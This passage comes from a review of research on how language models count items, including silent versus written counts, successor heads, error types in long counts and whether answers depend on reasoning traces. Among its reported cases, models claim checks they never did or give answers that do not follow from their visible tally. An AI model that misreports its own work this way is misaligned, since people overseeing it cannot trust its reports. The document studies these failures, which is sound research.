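
The head doesn't always favour the right successor, and when it doesn't, it tends to favour later members of the sequence over earlier ones. It also does unrelated work, such as completing acronyms. But on ordinary text, its most common useful contribution was to supply the next member of a sequence, for example in numbered lists. In an experiment by Gould and colleagues, successor heads were necessary for continuing such lists.

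A model with such a head can number a list without representing how many items the list contains. It only has to attend to the last number and apply a learned order, as it would with the months. This requires only the stable-order principle, the part of counting that a child can master by reciting the number words.

Nobody has yet shown that the models in the 2026 studies number their lists with successor heads. If they do, finding the next record and writing the next numeral are separate operations, and the model must write exactly one numeral for each record for the final number to be right. The unnumbered traces show that models can find the next record without writing numerals.

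### Which letters the answer depends on

Xue and colleagues studied written counting from the outside, by measuring how much each item influences the answer. In the main version of their letter-comparison task, one target letter appears in 22 of the 40 turns and the other in 18. They fit the regression

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

where xᵢ is 1 if the letter at position i is the first target and −1 if it is the second. The outcome y is how strongly the model's final scores favour the first target. The weight wᵢ shows how far a letter at position i moves the answer. All the weights should be equal in a model that counts properly, because an A in the third turn matters as much as an A in the thirty-ninth.

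Across seven models, direct answers depended mostly on the last few letters. The first letter had a small influence and the middle of the sequence had little. On average, the probability the models gave the correct answer was close to chance. When they thought before answering, they did better, and all 40 positions influenced the answer nearly equally.

In four of the models, Xue and colleagues found that the heads that attend most to the letters concentrated on the first and last ones at the final answer, with or without thinking. Even attention at that point therefore can't explain the even weights, which must come from something earlier in the trace.

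In the inspected traces, the models recounted the letters. In one 20-letter trial, attention in Gemma-4-E2B moved through the letters in order while the model counted, then did so again as it checked. When the model answered, part of its attention went to the counts and conclusions it had written. Across all the trials, trace length increased markedly with the number of letters and changed less with the difficulty of the comparison, as one would expect if the models were recounting.

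Xue and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours construction, in which thinking forms a count that the direct answer lacked. The uneven weights are evidence against the simplest version of readout, in which the model has an accurate total and merely reads it noisily. That noise would weaken the influence of all the letters about equally, rather than make the last few matter most.

But a model could hold an accurate total and still answer from the latest letters. Xue and colleagues say they cannot exclude readout, because they did not probe the hidden states for a running count. Reading a total stored at the last letter would also draw attention to that letter, which is where the model attends most when it answers directly. Their evidence of recounting comes from trials they selected as illustrations, and though they report that most other trials they inspected looked similar, they don't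 estimate how often recounting occurs. Attention to a written count doesn't prove that the count affects the answer. To test this, they propose changing the written counts or giving the model correct ones in advance.

Recounting is easier in this task than it would be for a plain row of letters, because each message has a label such as "Step 17/40" that lets the model go through the letters by number. The result may not carry over to letters in a single message.

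Construction is still the more likely explanation for exact counts at these lengths. It fits two findings by Shan and colleagues: the silent states often gave only a rough count, and erasing the trace before the answer usually made the total wrong. Readout remains plausible for the shorter lists and single words in earlier studies, where probes could often recover the right count even when the model's answer was wrong.

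### Counting by parts

A model can also count small groups silently, write out those counts, and construct the total from them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of one repeated word, such as "apple, apple, apple". They presented each list either whole or divided into parts by vertical bars. The parts had 6 to 9 items for the open-weight models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

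For each kind of list, one prompt asked for only the final total and another asked for written steps. With a divided list, the steps were a subtotal for each part, followed by the sum. These are the percentages of correct totals, for models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Items | Whole list, total only | Whole list, steps | Parts, total only | Parts, written subtotals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–20 | 38 | 45 | 20 | 95 |
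| Qwen2.5-7B | 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11–20 | 80 | 29 | 8 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24 | 26 | 11 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20 | 60 | 79 | 91 |

In every model except Gemini, writing out steps did little to improve counts of an undivided list and sometimes made them worse. When bars divided the list, writing out steps helped every model in the table. This supports the anchor explanation, because the apples are identical in both conditions and the bars give each written number, as in "Part 2: 7", a definite part of the list to refer to. However, the bars also keep each silent count short, so anchors may not explain the whole improvement.

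To see how Qwen2.5-7B obtains its subtotals, Hasani and colleagues copied the hidden state of a single token into an otherwise empty counting prompt and recorded the number the model gave. The results suggest that the model's internal count restarts after each bar. The hidden states at the last item and comma of a part hold the number of items in that part. When the model writes the subtotal, it attends strongly to those two tokens and much less to the earlier items.

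The researchers then interfered with each step. When they set the states of a part's last item and comma to zero, the probability of the correct subtotal fell sharply. Blocking attention in individual heads had the largest effects in layer 22, where one head mattered most for the subtotals and another for the final sum.

They also swapped hidden states between two finished sets of subtotals. One trace had subtotals of 7, 4 and 8, which add up to 19, and the other had 5, 6 and 3, which add up to 14. When the researchers exchanged the middle-layer states around the second subtotal and left the written digits unchanged, the model's totals shifted to 21 and 12, the sums it would get if the 4 and the 6 had changed places. The model does add up the subtotals, but it takes their values from the hidden states at those tokens and not only from the written digits.

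Most errors arose in the subtotals. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53% on the subtotals but 86% on adding up the numbers it had written, and GPT-4o added its subtotals correctly every time. Writing thus lets a model count further than it can silently, but the model still counts each subtotal silently, and mistakes there carry through to the total.

The silent count restarts at each bar, which also helps explain why divided lists can be harder when the model gives only a total. The last part's count is easy to read, but the model still has to combine it with the other parts' counts. On lists of 11 to 30 items, 44% of Llama 3 8B's wrong totals and 13% of Qwen2.5-7B's equaled the size of the largest part.

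Hasani and colleagues attribute the limit on silent counting to the number of layers. In principle, a transformer doesn't need more layers to count more items, so depth would limit only the method these models have learned. The researchers' own method also has a practical limit, because someone has to put the bars in the list and know roughly how many items the model can count silently.

Not every model needs to write down the subtotals. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen trained for mathematics, counted only 4% of undivided lists of 41 to 50 items correctly when it gave just the total. When bars divided the lists, it got 75% right without writing any subtotals and 52% right when it wrote them.

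## Where do errors enter a written count?

Any operation in a written count can fail, and the final number rarely shows which one did. The traces in this table are made-up examples.

| Where the error enters | Illustration | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling the item | The r's in "strawberry": s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, y 2. Total: 2 | 3 |
| Skipping an item | Records about Oslo, Rome, Delhi and Lima: 1. Oslo, 2. Delhi, 3. Lima. Total: 3 | 4 |
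| Repeating an item | The same records: 1. Oslo, 2. Rome, 3. Rome, 4. Delhi, 5. Lima. Total: 5 | 4 |
| Advancing the number | Thirty cities: … 28. Quito, 29. Cairo, 40. Paris. Total: 40 | 30 |
| Stopping | A row of 47 a's: 1. a, 2. a, … 50. a. Total: 50 | 47 |
| Adding subtotals | The same row in groups: 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 7 = 57 | 47 |
| Reporting the result | The r's in "strawberry": r 1, r 2, r 3. Total: 2 | 3 |

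Models rarely write the wrong next number, but they often end the list in the wrong place when the items are identical.

### Misspelling the item

Tokens don't show the individual letters in a word, so a model that counts letters in writing has to spell the word first. Models rarely misspell ordinary words. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4 on spelling 1,000 single-token words, and the model spelled 999 correctly. Its one error was "beckend" for "backend", which has the right number of letters, but a correct count of the letters in that misspelling would give two e's instead of one and no a's instead of one.

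Random strings are much harder to spell. If GPT-4o mini spelled tokens as reliably as GPT-4 did in that test, it would spell a string of 35 letters, or about 12 tokens, correctly roughly 99% of the time. But when Zhang and colleagues tested its written counts of the a's in strings of 30 to 40 letters, the counts were right 56.1% of the time when each letter was its own token and only 2.0% of the time when the letters were unseparated. If spelling explained the whole difference, the model would have to misspell about one token in four, which is plausible for fragments such as "abba" that few texts spell out.

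The direction of the errors also suggests that the model misses letters. Zhang and colleagues examined GPT-4o mini's wrong counts of the letter a at this length and found that every error on unseparated strings was an undercount. They suggest that the model might count no a's in a token such as "abaa", which has three. When spaces or commas separated the letters, some errors were overcounts. When each letter was its own token, the very large errors disappeared and most wrong counts were one to three too low. Skipped letters seem a better explanation for these small errors than the arithmetic slips to which Zhang and colleagues attribute them, because an arithmetic slip could just as easily make the count too high.

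Models can also overcount letters. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reports that when a letter occurs only once in a word, most wrong answers are too high. The models rarely counted a letter that was absent, and they made far more errors on letters that occurred more than once. The paper compares letters that occur twice in the same token with letters that occur twice in different tokens, and concludes that tokenization is not the main problem. So undercounting seems to be specific to strings that the model can't reliably split into parts.

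### Skipping or repeating an item

*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that a model listing the relevant parts of a document in one go will miss some and repeat others, even with unlimited room to write. Without a fixed order to follow, it cannot tell whether the list is complete. Longer lists add the risk that the model stops before writing down everything it recognized. The paper's remedy is to have an ordinary program control the enumeration and give the model one small step at a time.

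Records scattered through a passage come in a fixed order, which may be why Qwen3-8B listed them almost without error in the tests by Shan and colleagues.

When Shan and colleagues replaced the hidden states of the latest item with those of a neighbouring one, the models usually skipped or repeated a record. Models could make the same errors without intervention if the hidden states at the end of one item happen to resemble those of its neighbour, but Shan and colleagues did not test whether this explains such errors.

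If a model repeats a city in a list, the model or a reader can see the repetition and catch it. In a row of a's, "17. a, 18. a" looks the same whether or not the model has skipped or repeated an item. The mistake shows only at the end, when the list is longer or shorter than the row.

### Advancing the number

Writing the next numeral is probably the most reliable part of a written count. Gould and colleagues collected 64 passages of real text that continue a numbered sequence, such as a list, footnotes or Roman numerals. In all 64, the successor head they had identified in the small model Pythia-1.4B contributed more to the right continuation than any other attention head. This shows that even a small model has a part suited to the job, though it doesn't measure how often models get the next number right. Dai and Fan sorted hundreds of failed counts into nine kinds, none of which is a wrong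 next number.

Some models lose a large unit from an otherwise accurate count. In one scan by Dai and Fan, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 56 answers for rows longer than its capacity. The last digit was right in 49 of them, but the whole number was right in only 9. Of the 47 wrong answers, 32 were exactly 100 too low. For a row of 297, for instance, the model might answer 197.

When Dai and Fan asked Gemini 3.7 Flash for the number in English words, 31 of 62 errors were still exactly 100 too low, and when they asked for separate digits, 42 of 58 were, so the model doesn't drop the hundred while writing its final answer. It could have dropped it earlier, in the trace it writes before answering (a median of 1,800 tokens), perhaps by miscounting the groups.

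### How long counts fail

To find out what goes wrong in long counts, Dai and Fan retrieved the stored traces from their scans of identical items, which were available for 117 of the 122 measurements with thinking on. They took up to 16 traces from each measurement, spread evenly over the row lengths, for a total of 1,728. They read all 697 that led to a wrong answer or no answer, and 305 correct ones from rows near or above the model's capacity.

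They classified each trace by the method the model tried, the way it failed, and whether the answer followed from the visible work. A language model helped with the classification under fixed rules. This table gives the results for the 697 failures, with two of the nine kinds combined in the last row:

| What went wrong | Traces |
|---|---|
| The model copied the row inaccurately and counted the copy | 26 |
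| The list ran on past the end of the row | 96 |
| The list stopped at a round number | 125 |
| The model counted in groups and got the size of the last one wrong | 95 |
| The model used a correct formula with a quantity it had not measured | 56 |
| The model kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens | 140 |
| The model had a number but did not deliver it in its reply | 55 |
| The answer did not come from a count in the trace | 104 |

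The exact shares may be off, partly because some providers show only a summary of the model's trace, which can leave out the step where the error occurred. The sample also includes many rows longer than the model could count, so it is better evidence of how models fail beyond their limit than of occasional slips within it. Correct and incorrect traces can also look alike. Dai and Fan found that several models used the same wording for counts below their limit and for failed counts a few dozen items later.

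### When the list loses contact with the row

In 247 of the 697 failures, the model enumerated but counted its own text instead of the input. This group includes the inaccurate copies, the lists that ran on and the lists that stopped at a round number.

When a model lists distinct records, it has to look up each one in the input before writing it down. In a row of a's, the line after "14. a" is almost certainly "15. a", so the model can write it without consulting the row. It needs the row only to decide when to stop. If it fails to detect the end of the row, it can keep adding lines with the right number and letter. Its total will then match the number of lines it wrote but not the number of a's in the row.

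In the study by Dai and Fan, one model counted to 1,000, then wrote "that was a simulation of counting to 1000" and added that it still had to count the actual string. Other lists also ended at a round number. Stopping at a round number gives the right answer whenever a row has exactly that many items, so a few correct answers at round lengths are weak evidence that a model can count that far.

Dai and Fan propose that a model's remaining sense of the total determines where its list stops. Once that sense is gone, the list follows the model's expectations, such as a preference for round numbers or for continuing a pattern. This is an interpretation of the traces, since they did not measure hidden states while the models were writing.

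Models also prefer round numbers in other settings. In 2024, Barbero and colleagues gave a model long sums of ones and found that it often answered 100 when there were about a hundred ones or more. Enumeration nearly removed the bias toward certain totals in Ait Hou and colleagues' short lists, but in a long row of identical items, the same kind of bias can affect where the model stops enumerating.

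Some models, including several from DeepSeek, count much further in writing than they can silently, so a silent count of the whole row can't determine where they stop. They may get further by dividing the row into groups, since each group needs only a short silent count.

### Copying a row without counting it

If a model loses its place in a row of identical items, it should make mistakes even when it doesn't have to count. Dai and Fan confirmed this by having two models pass an exact copy of a row to a software tool. Gemini 3.7 Flash could copy up to 420 items exactly, and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. On longer rows, Gemini left out blocks of items, usually in round numbers, which made its copies 50 to 200 items too short. Claude repeated material, which made its copies as many as 475 items too long.

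Both failures resemble errors in the written counts. Gemini's missing blocks are like the missing hundreds in its answers, and Claude's overlong copies are like the lists that run past the end of the row. Copying involves no numbers, so faulty arithmetic can't have caused these failures.

The same failure may not limit both tasks, since Claude Sonnet 5 can copy far longer rows than it can count. As Dai and Fan acknowledge, the test also can't show whether a model misreads the row, loses its place in it or stops writing at the wrong time.

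Copying errors matter outside counting experiments because software agents often pass data from one tool to another by writing it out again. If the data contains several hundred identical entries, the copy may be wrong without any warning. Dai and Fan recommend passing a reference to the stored data instead.

### Adding the subtotals

Errors in grouped counts come mainly from the groups and only occasionally from the addition, as Hasani and colleagues found with lists already divided into parts. Dai and Fan collected traces in which the model had to divide the row itself. In 95 failures, it handled the earlier groups correctly but got the size of the last one wrong. A model that divides 47 items into tens uses a fixed size for every full group, so only the number of groups and the size of the last one depend on the row. To get seven for the last group, the model has to identify where the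 row ends, as it does when it writes a numbered list.

These 95 traces, the 96 lists that ran on and the 125 that stopped at a round number all involve the end of the row. Together they make up 316 of the 697 failures, or 45%. Most of the written steps in these traces can be correct.

In another 56 traces, the model applied a valid rule to a quantity it had only guessed. A row separated by commas always has one more item than commas. In another made-up example, a model might write "there are 49 commas, so there are 50 items" for a row of 47 items. The rule and the arithmetic are right, but the model never counted the commas, and counting them would have been as hard as counting the items.

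### Failing to finish or to report the result

In the most common failure, which occurred in 140 traces, the model kept recounting the row to check its answer, in nearly the same way each time, until it reached the token limit. Sometimes it found the right total and then abandoned it.

The number of tokens grows roughly in proportion to the length of the row until the row exceeds the model's capacity, then rises suddenly. One model used a median of 1,400 tokens over the ten rows just before the limit and 21,000 over the ten just after it. Another model's median rose from 16,000 to the maximum of 32,768. A few more items can't account for a fifteenfold increase, so the extra tokens must come from repeated attempts.

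A larger token allowance mostly lets the model repeat itself more. Dai and Fan retested 16 thinking models with four times as many tokens, and eight still used up the entire allowance on rows of 40 to 100 items. The six models whose token use they plotted ran out of tokens at nearly the same row lengths as before.

Above capacity, the median trace length was about 2,100 tokens for traces that led to the right answer, 2,700 for those that led to a wrong number and 6,400 for those that led to no number. A hard row can make a model both write more and fail more often, so these figures don't show that writing more causes errors.

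Such loops can occur even when the items are distinct. Shan and colleagues examined the 12 traces in which Qwen3-32B ran out of tokens on a long passage with only one record. Nine repeated the same phrases, while the other three went on to list things such as years, paragraph numbers and supposed records. Although there was little to count, the model still had to establish that the passage contained no more records.

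Even a completed count may not reach the user. In 55 of the traces that Dai and Fan read, the model had worked out a number but left it in the trace or lost it to faulty formatting. *UNICBench* (2026), a benchmark for counting in images, text and audio, has a separate error category for traces so long or incomplete that the scoring software can't extract an answer.

A model can also write out a count correctly and then report a different number. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tests six models on counting letters in "raspberry", three invented words and a word without the target letter. It scores only the final answers, because traces "routinely enumerate the letters correctly" and still end in a wrong count. The paper gives no rate for these mismatches, so they may be less common than "routinely" implies. They also make it unclear whether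 the answer depends on the written count.

### Do small slips explain the limit?

The formula that Shan and colleagues fitted to thinking models rests on a simple theory, in which every item carries the same small, independent risk of a slip. If that risk is g, and we leave out their term for failures unrelated to the count, the chance of a correct count of N items is

P(right) = (1 − g)^N

With a risk of 1% per item, this chance falls from about 82% for 20 items to 37% for 100.

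The formula fitted their results well, but the lists had at most 20 records, and many different patterns of error look similar over such a short range. The fit also does not carry over well to longer passages. Shan and colleagues let the risk per record grow in proportion to passage length and fitted the formula on passages of up to 20,000 tokens. When they applied it to passages of 25,000 to 100,000 tokens, the typical prediction error was 44 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 18 for Gemma-4-31B.

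Rows of identical items allow a sharper test, because Dai and Fan measured how quickly accuracy falls near the limit. The formula predicts 80% accuracy at N = ln 0.8 / ln(1 − g) and 20% at N = ln 0.2 / ln(1 − g). The second length is about 7.2 times the first, whatever the risk g. With a risk of 1%, accuracy would fall to 80% at 22 items, 50% at 69 and 20% at 160. The fall from 80% to 20% would span 138 items, twice the model's capacity of 69.

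Across the models that Dai and Fan rescanned, the fall typically took up only a tenth of the capacity. Some of those models were answering immediately, so their results say nothing about written counts. But four of the records come from models that were thinking, and wrong answers rather than the token limit determined the capacity of each. The last two columns of this table show what independent slips would predict for a model with the same capacity:

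| Model, thinking on | Capacity | Last length with at least 80% right | First length with at most 20% right | Predicted length for 80% | Predicted length for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 103 | 98 | 107 | 33 | 239 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152 | 133 | 159 | 49 | 353 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 93 | 134 | 31 | 223 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 347 | 391 | 113 | 817 |

A constant, independent risk of a slip at each item doesn't explain these results. With such a risk, OpenAI's o3 would have become noticeably unreliable at about 33 items but still been right one time in five at 239. Instead, it remained reliable to 98 items and was almost never correct by 107. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, which declined most gradually, fell from 80% to 20% over less than half the model's capacity.

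Small changes to the theory don't fix it. A fixed chance of failure on every row, like the one in the formula Shan and colleagues fitted, would make the predicted fall even more gradual, and so would slips that sometimes cancel out.

Accuracy could fall more steeply if the risk of error rose along the row, but the risk would have to rise very fast. Suppose the risk at each item is proportional to some power of its position. To match GPT-5.6 Sol's results, the risk at the hundredth item would have to be about 20 times the risk at the fiftieth. To match o3's, it would have to be about three million times as high. With an increase that large, it makes more sense to say that the procedure works up to a certain length and then breaks down.

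The traces suggest that models may fail at judging where the row ends. If a model can make that judgement only up to a certain length, its accuracy will collapse at that length however carefully it writes each line. This would also explain why so many failures involve the end of the row. But a model could instead lose its place abruptly in the middle of a row, and the final answer would look the same.

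Models can carry out the individual steps much more reliably in tasks with anchors. With thinking on, GPT-5.6 Terra followed a four-state machine for up to 320 steps and was right 97% of the time over the whole range, which implies about one error in 5,000 steps. At that rate, it would count a row of 115 items correctly about 98% of the time, but its count of identical items fails at 115.

For distinct items, the theory that errors are independent slips remains reasonable, though nobody has tested it on lists long enough to reveal a sudden limit. The type of error affects whether repeating a count improves it. If errors are independent slips, separate counts will tend to go wrong in different ways, so the most common total is probably right. Past the limit for identical items, each count is likely to fail, and a shared tendency toward round numbers can make several counts produce the same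 wrong total.

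## Does the written count determine the answer?

A correct answer after a list doesn't show that the list produced the answer. Suppose a model lists ten city records and then replies "10". It may have copied the number from the last line, counted the lines, or gone back to the passage. It may also have arrived at ten before it wrote anything. If the model makes no mistakes, all of these methods give the same number. To tell them apart, researchers can erase the written reasoning, edit it, or look for answers that contradict it or don't follow from it.

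### Erasing the list

The clearest evidence that models depend on the list comes from Shan and colleagues. They took finished traces from Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B for 100 passages, ten for each count from one to ten, and kept the text fixed. They then set the hidden states to zero either at the original records or across the whole trace, and let the model answer. They repeated the test with thinking off, using bulleted lists that the models had written without numbers. These are the percentages of correct totals:

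| Model and kind of trace | Nothing erased | Original records erased | Trace erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 97 | 97 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, thinking | 70 | 70 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B, bulleted list | 100 | 91 | 12 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, bulleted list | 79 | 62 | 30 |

With thinking on, erasing the original records did not change accuracy, so the models no longer needed them once the trace was complete. Erasing the trace left Qwen with 1 correct answer in 100 and Gemma with 15. Always answering with the same number between one and ten would have given 10 correct answers.

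The thinking results don't show which part of the trace the answer depends on. As Shan and colleagues note, erasing the whole trace removes the content of the records along with the count. It also removes any total the model has already stated, and the answer could be a copy of that total.

The bulleted lists are more informative because they contain neither numbers nor an earlier total. Erasing them still lowered scores the most, so the answer depends on the listed items even when there is no numeral to copy. But erasing the original records also lowered Qwen's score by 9 points and Gemma's by 17. Without written numbers, the models apparently use the original records as well as the list.

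Zeroing the hidden states may also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to counting. The passage was still intact when the researchers erased the trace, so the model could have counted the records silently instead. Thirty of the passages contained three records or fewer, which models can usually count silently, at least in short passages. Yet Qwen got at least 29 of those 30 wrong. Either it stops using the passage once it has written a trace, or the zeroed states interfere with its answer more generally. Erasing an equally long stretch of generated text with no items in it would help separate these explanations, but the researchers did not run this control.

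Written subtotals provide evidence, without erasing anything, that the final answer depends on the written count. When Hasani and colleagues divided lists into parts, the totals were right about as often as the subtotals: 51% against 53% for Qwen2.5-7B, 49% against 48% for Llama 3 8B, and 89% for both in GPT-4o. A model with an independent count of the whole list should often reach the right total despite a wrong subtotal, but these figures suggest that this rarely happened. In Qwen2.5-7B, swapping the hidden states behind one subtotal also changed the total, which is more direct evidence that the model uses its intermediate results.

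### Answers that don't follow from the trace

The main evidence that the answer does not depend on the written count comes from traces that Dai and Fan collected from models counting identical items. Among the traces they read, 697 had incorrect answers, and in 434 of these (62%) the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some of the 434 contained no arithmetic, some broke off, and some contradicted the answer. In others, the model justified a number it had given before it began to count.

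Dai and Fan also examined 80 correct answers for rows longer than the model's counting capacity and found no completed enumeration in 30 of them. One model with a capacity of 132 was given a row of 198. It abandoned its tally at 93 and then wrote, "I'll settle on 198 as my count." Dai and Fan conclude that the count was available to the model without enumeration, so the written trace only accompanied a readout of it.

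That may be true of this model, but the 30 cases are weaker evidence than they look, because they were selected for being correct. Models usually answer wrongly beyond their capacity, and a few of several hundred guesses will be right by luck. For example, a random guess within ten of the true count is right one time in 21. The lucky answers would still require a rough idea of the total, which an abandoned tally can't supply, but not an exact hidden count.

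In 57 of the incorrect traces, the model stated a number before counting and then produced checks that agreed with it. In a made-up example, a model guesses that a row of 47 items has 50, then counts in tens and again by commas, and gets 50 both times. This agreement is poor evidence that the number is right, because the same model writes every check with its first guess already in the text.

In another 47 traces, the model described checking its answer without doing any visible work. One model with a capacity of 119 gave 36 as the count for a row of only 37. It wrote that it had "performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count", but the trace contained no tally.

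These two groups make up the 104 failures in which the answer did not come from a count in the trace. This is far fewer than the 434 because Dai and Fan labelled two different things. One label gives the single main way a trace failed, and the other records whether the answer follows from the visible work, however the trace failed. For instance, a list that runs past the end of the row is labelled a runaway list even if the model then reports a number that appears nowhere in it.

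The totals show that this second kind of mismatch must be fairly common. Even if the 434 include all 104 of these traces and all 195 in which the model ran out of tokens or failed to deliver its result, the remaining 135 must come from the 398 traces in which the model enumerated or calculated something. So in at least a third of those 398, the visible work did not lead to the answer.

However, not all of the 434 show that the model got its answer from somewhere else. When a trace breaks off at the token limit, the model may never have given a number. Where the provider shows only a summary, Dai and Fan could not tell whether the model never wrote a tally or the summary left it out.

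The "raspberry" traces described earlier show that a correct list doesn't always determine the answer. In those traces, a complete count contradicts the answer, so missing steps are a less likely explanation.

### Why the two results differ

Erasing a trace tests whether the answer relies on the text, while Dai and Fan's label tests whether the visible work could have produced the number, so both results could be true of the same trace. Suppose a model estimates 36 without counting in writing, writes "36" at the start of its trace, and keeps that number until it answers. If it copies the answer from the trace, erasing the trace will change the answer, even though the written work did not produce the number.

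A model usually can't reliably count more than a few scattered records without writing them out, so the list is its best source for the total. When the items are identical, the model may well have a count before it starts writing, and the list is less useful because nothing distinguishes one item from the next.

List length probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' results. Shan and colleagues erased lists of at most ten records, which the models could usually enumerate correctly. Many of Dai and Fan's traces come from rows that were too long for the model to count by any method. Once the written count has failed, the model has to guess, give up or report an unreliable number.

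The models differ too, since the erasure results come from two small open-weight models and Dai and Fan's traces come from many providers' models. But the same model can depend on its trace in one task and hardly at all in another. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, tested Qwen3-8B, one of the two models in the erasure experiment, on yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. At each layer, they replaced the trace's hidden states with states from a run without a trace and measured how much less likely the reference answer became. They compared this with the effect of replacing the same number of randomly chosen states outside the trace.

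On their scale, 0 means the trace states mattered no more than the others, and 1 is the maximum. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.0014. It apparently depends on its trace much more when counting records than when answering these questions, although the methods are too different for a direct comparison. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues changed one layer at a time, and they warn that a model could score low and still use its trace. Earlier layers could already have moved information from the trace to other tokens.

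The choice of traces matters as well. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how testing only correct answers can distort a measure of dependence. Let A be 1 when an answer depends on the trace and 0 when it doesn't, and let C be 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Restricting the test to correct answers changes the measured rate of dependence by

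Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where the covariance is positive if correct answers depend on the trace more often than wrong ones. The same algebra gives a change of −Cov(A, C) / P(C = 0) for a test restricted to wrong answers.

For example, suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its answer depends on the trace in 90% of the correct cases and 50% of the wrong ones. Overall, the answer depends on the trace in 82% of cases. Testing only correct answers would give 90%, 8 points too high, and testing only wrong answers would give 50%, 32 points too low. Testing only failures can therefore be very misleading when a model usually succeeds.

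Pan and Pan measured this effect on arithmetic problems by checking how often answers changed as they should after an edit. GLM-5.3's answers did so 7.4 percentage points more often on correctly answered problems than on all problems, and the gap was positive for all four models tested. Nobody has measured the gap for counting. If it goes in the same direction there, Dai and Fan's 62% overstates how often answers don't follow from traces in general, because it covers only failures. Shan and colleagues did not select their 100 passages by whether the answer was right, so this bias doesn't affect their result.

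### Changing a number or an item

A more precise test than erasing the whole trace would be to edit the list and let the model continue. Suppose a model has written a numbered list of ten records but has not yet stated a total. Three edits would separate the main routes to the answer:

| Edit | Answer if the model copies the last number | Answer if it counts the lines | Answer if it uses the passage or an earlier silent count |
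|---|---|---|---|
| Change the last number from 10 to 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete the fourth line but keep the other numbers | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Delete the fourth line and renumber the rest | 9 | 9 | 10 |

A model that always gave the last number would resemble the children who follow a last-word rule. An answer of ten after all three edits could also mean that the model detected the change and corrected the list.

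No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made such edits to a written counting trace. Xue and colleagues only propose such a test. Hasani and colleagues come closest by swapping subtotals, but they did not change the written digits. *Give the Model a Finger* edits tags on a picture rather than a written trace.

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) applies this kind of edit to written multiplication and to dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining solutions to smaller ones. It changes an intermediate value, such as a digit or a carry in a multiplication, deletes everything after that value, and has the model complete the trace. The same procedure would work for a numbered list.

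Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning traces from questions that Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024, had answered correctly. They corrupted one step of each trace, removed the steps after it and made the model continue. On three computational tasks, including object counting, the error reached the final answer in 18.6 to 24.2% of cases, depending on the task, compared with an average of 40.9% across the whole benchmark.

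The edits in those tasks were verbal, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one. None specifically changed a number in the tally, so the results are weak evidence that written counts have little influence on the answer. The kind of edit may matter a great deal. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in multistep arithmetic, another of the three tasks, the error reached the answer 64.5% of the time.

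Altering numbers or operations had a smaller effect on easier school mathematics problems, where only 3.9% of the errors reached the answer. Jia and Mu conclude that models depend more on their traces when the task is hard for them. If counting follows the same pattern, a model might ignore a wrong number in a list of four items, which it can count silently, but carry one through to the total in a list of forty.

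## Can the counting move inside the model?

Children learn to count aloud and can later count in their heads. Xue and colleagues call this kind of change amortization, in which a person or animal puts in most of the effort for a common computation while learning it and little each time afterwards.

A person who counts silently usually still goes through the items one by one. A language model has too few layers to do this for a long list in one forward pass, so it would have to learn a different procedure, such as adding up many items in parallel.

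### Practice within a conversation

Xue and colleagues tested whether practice improves direct answers in their letter-comparison task. Each of seven models played ten games in one conversation with thinking off. Each game had 20 letters and two new target letters, one of which appeared two more times than the other. The model could answer early or wait for more letters. After each game it was told only whether its answer was correct.

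The models got worse with practice, giving less probability to the correct answer over the ten games even though their choices became more concentrated on one option. The final letter also had more influence in the last three games than in the first three, which strengthened the bias toward recent letters already present in direct answers.

Overconfidence could explain part of this decline. The researchers scored each answer as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct letter, so confident mistakes worsen the score most. A model that is right half the time averages 0.71 if it always gives its choice a probability of 60%, but 1.20 if it gives 90%. Its score can therefore get worse even if it makes no more mistakes. But the models clearly did not learn to give every letter equal weight, which counting requires.

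This experiment tests learning from context, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Ten right-or-wrong verdicts provide at most ten bits of information, and they include neither the true counts nor instructions for keeping them. The conversation also grew longer with every game, which alone could have made the answers worse. As Xue and colleagues acknowledge, the result leaves open whether training could move the counting inside the model.

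### Training with and without a list

Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch, each with four layers and about 12.7 million parameters. Each input listed three characters, such as T, b and n, followed by 256 shuffled characters from Shakespeare. The transformers had to count how many of the 256 matched any of the three, a total that was always between 1 and 10. One learned to give the total immediately, while the other learned to write out the matching characters in order, without numbers, before giving the total.

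After 1.28 million training examples each, the transformer that wrote lists was right 95% of the time, and the one that didn't was right 21% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The researchers trained only one transformer of each kind, so another run could give different figures.

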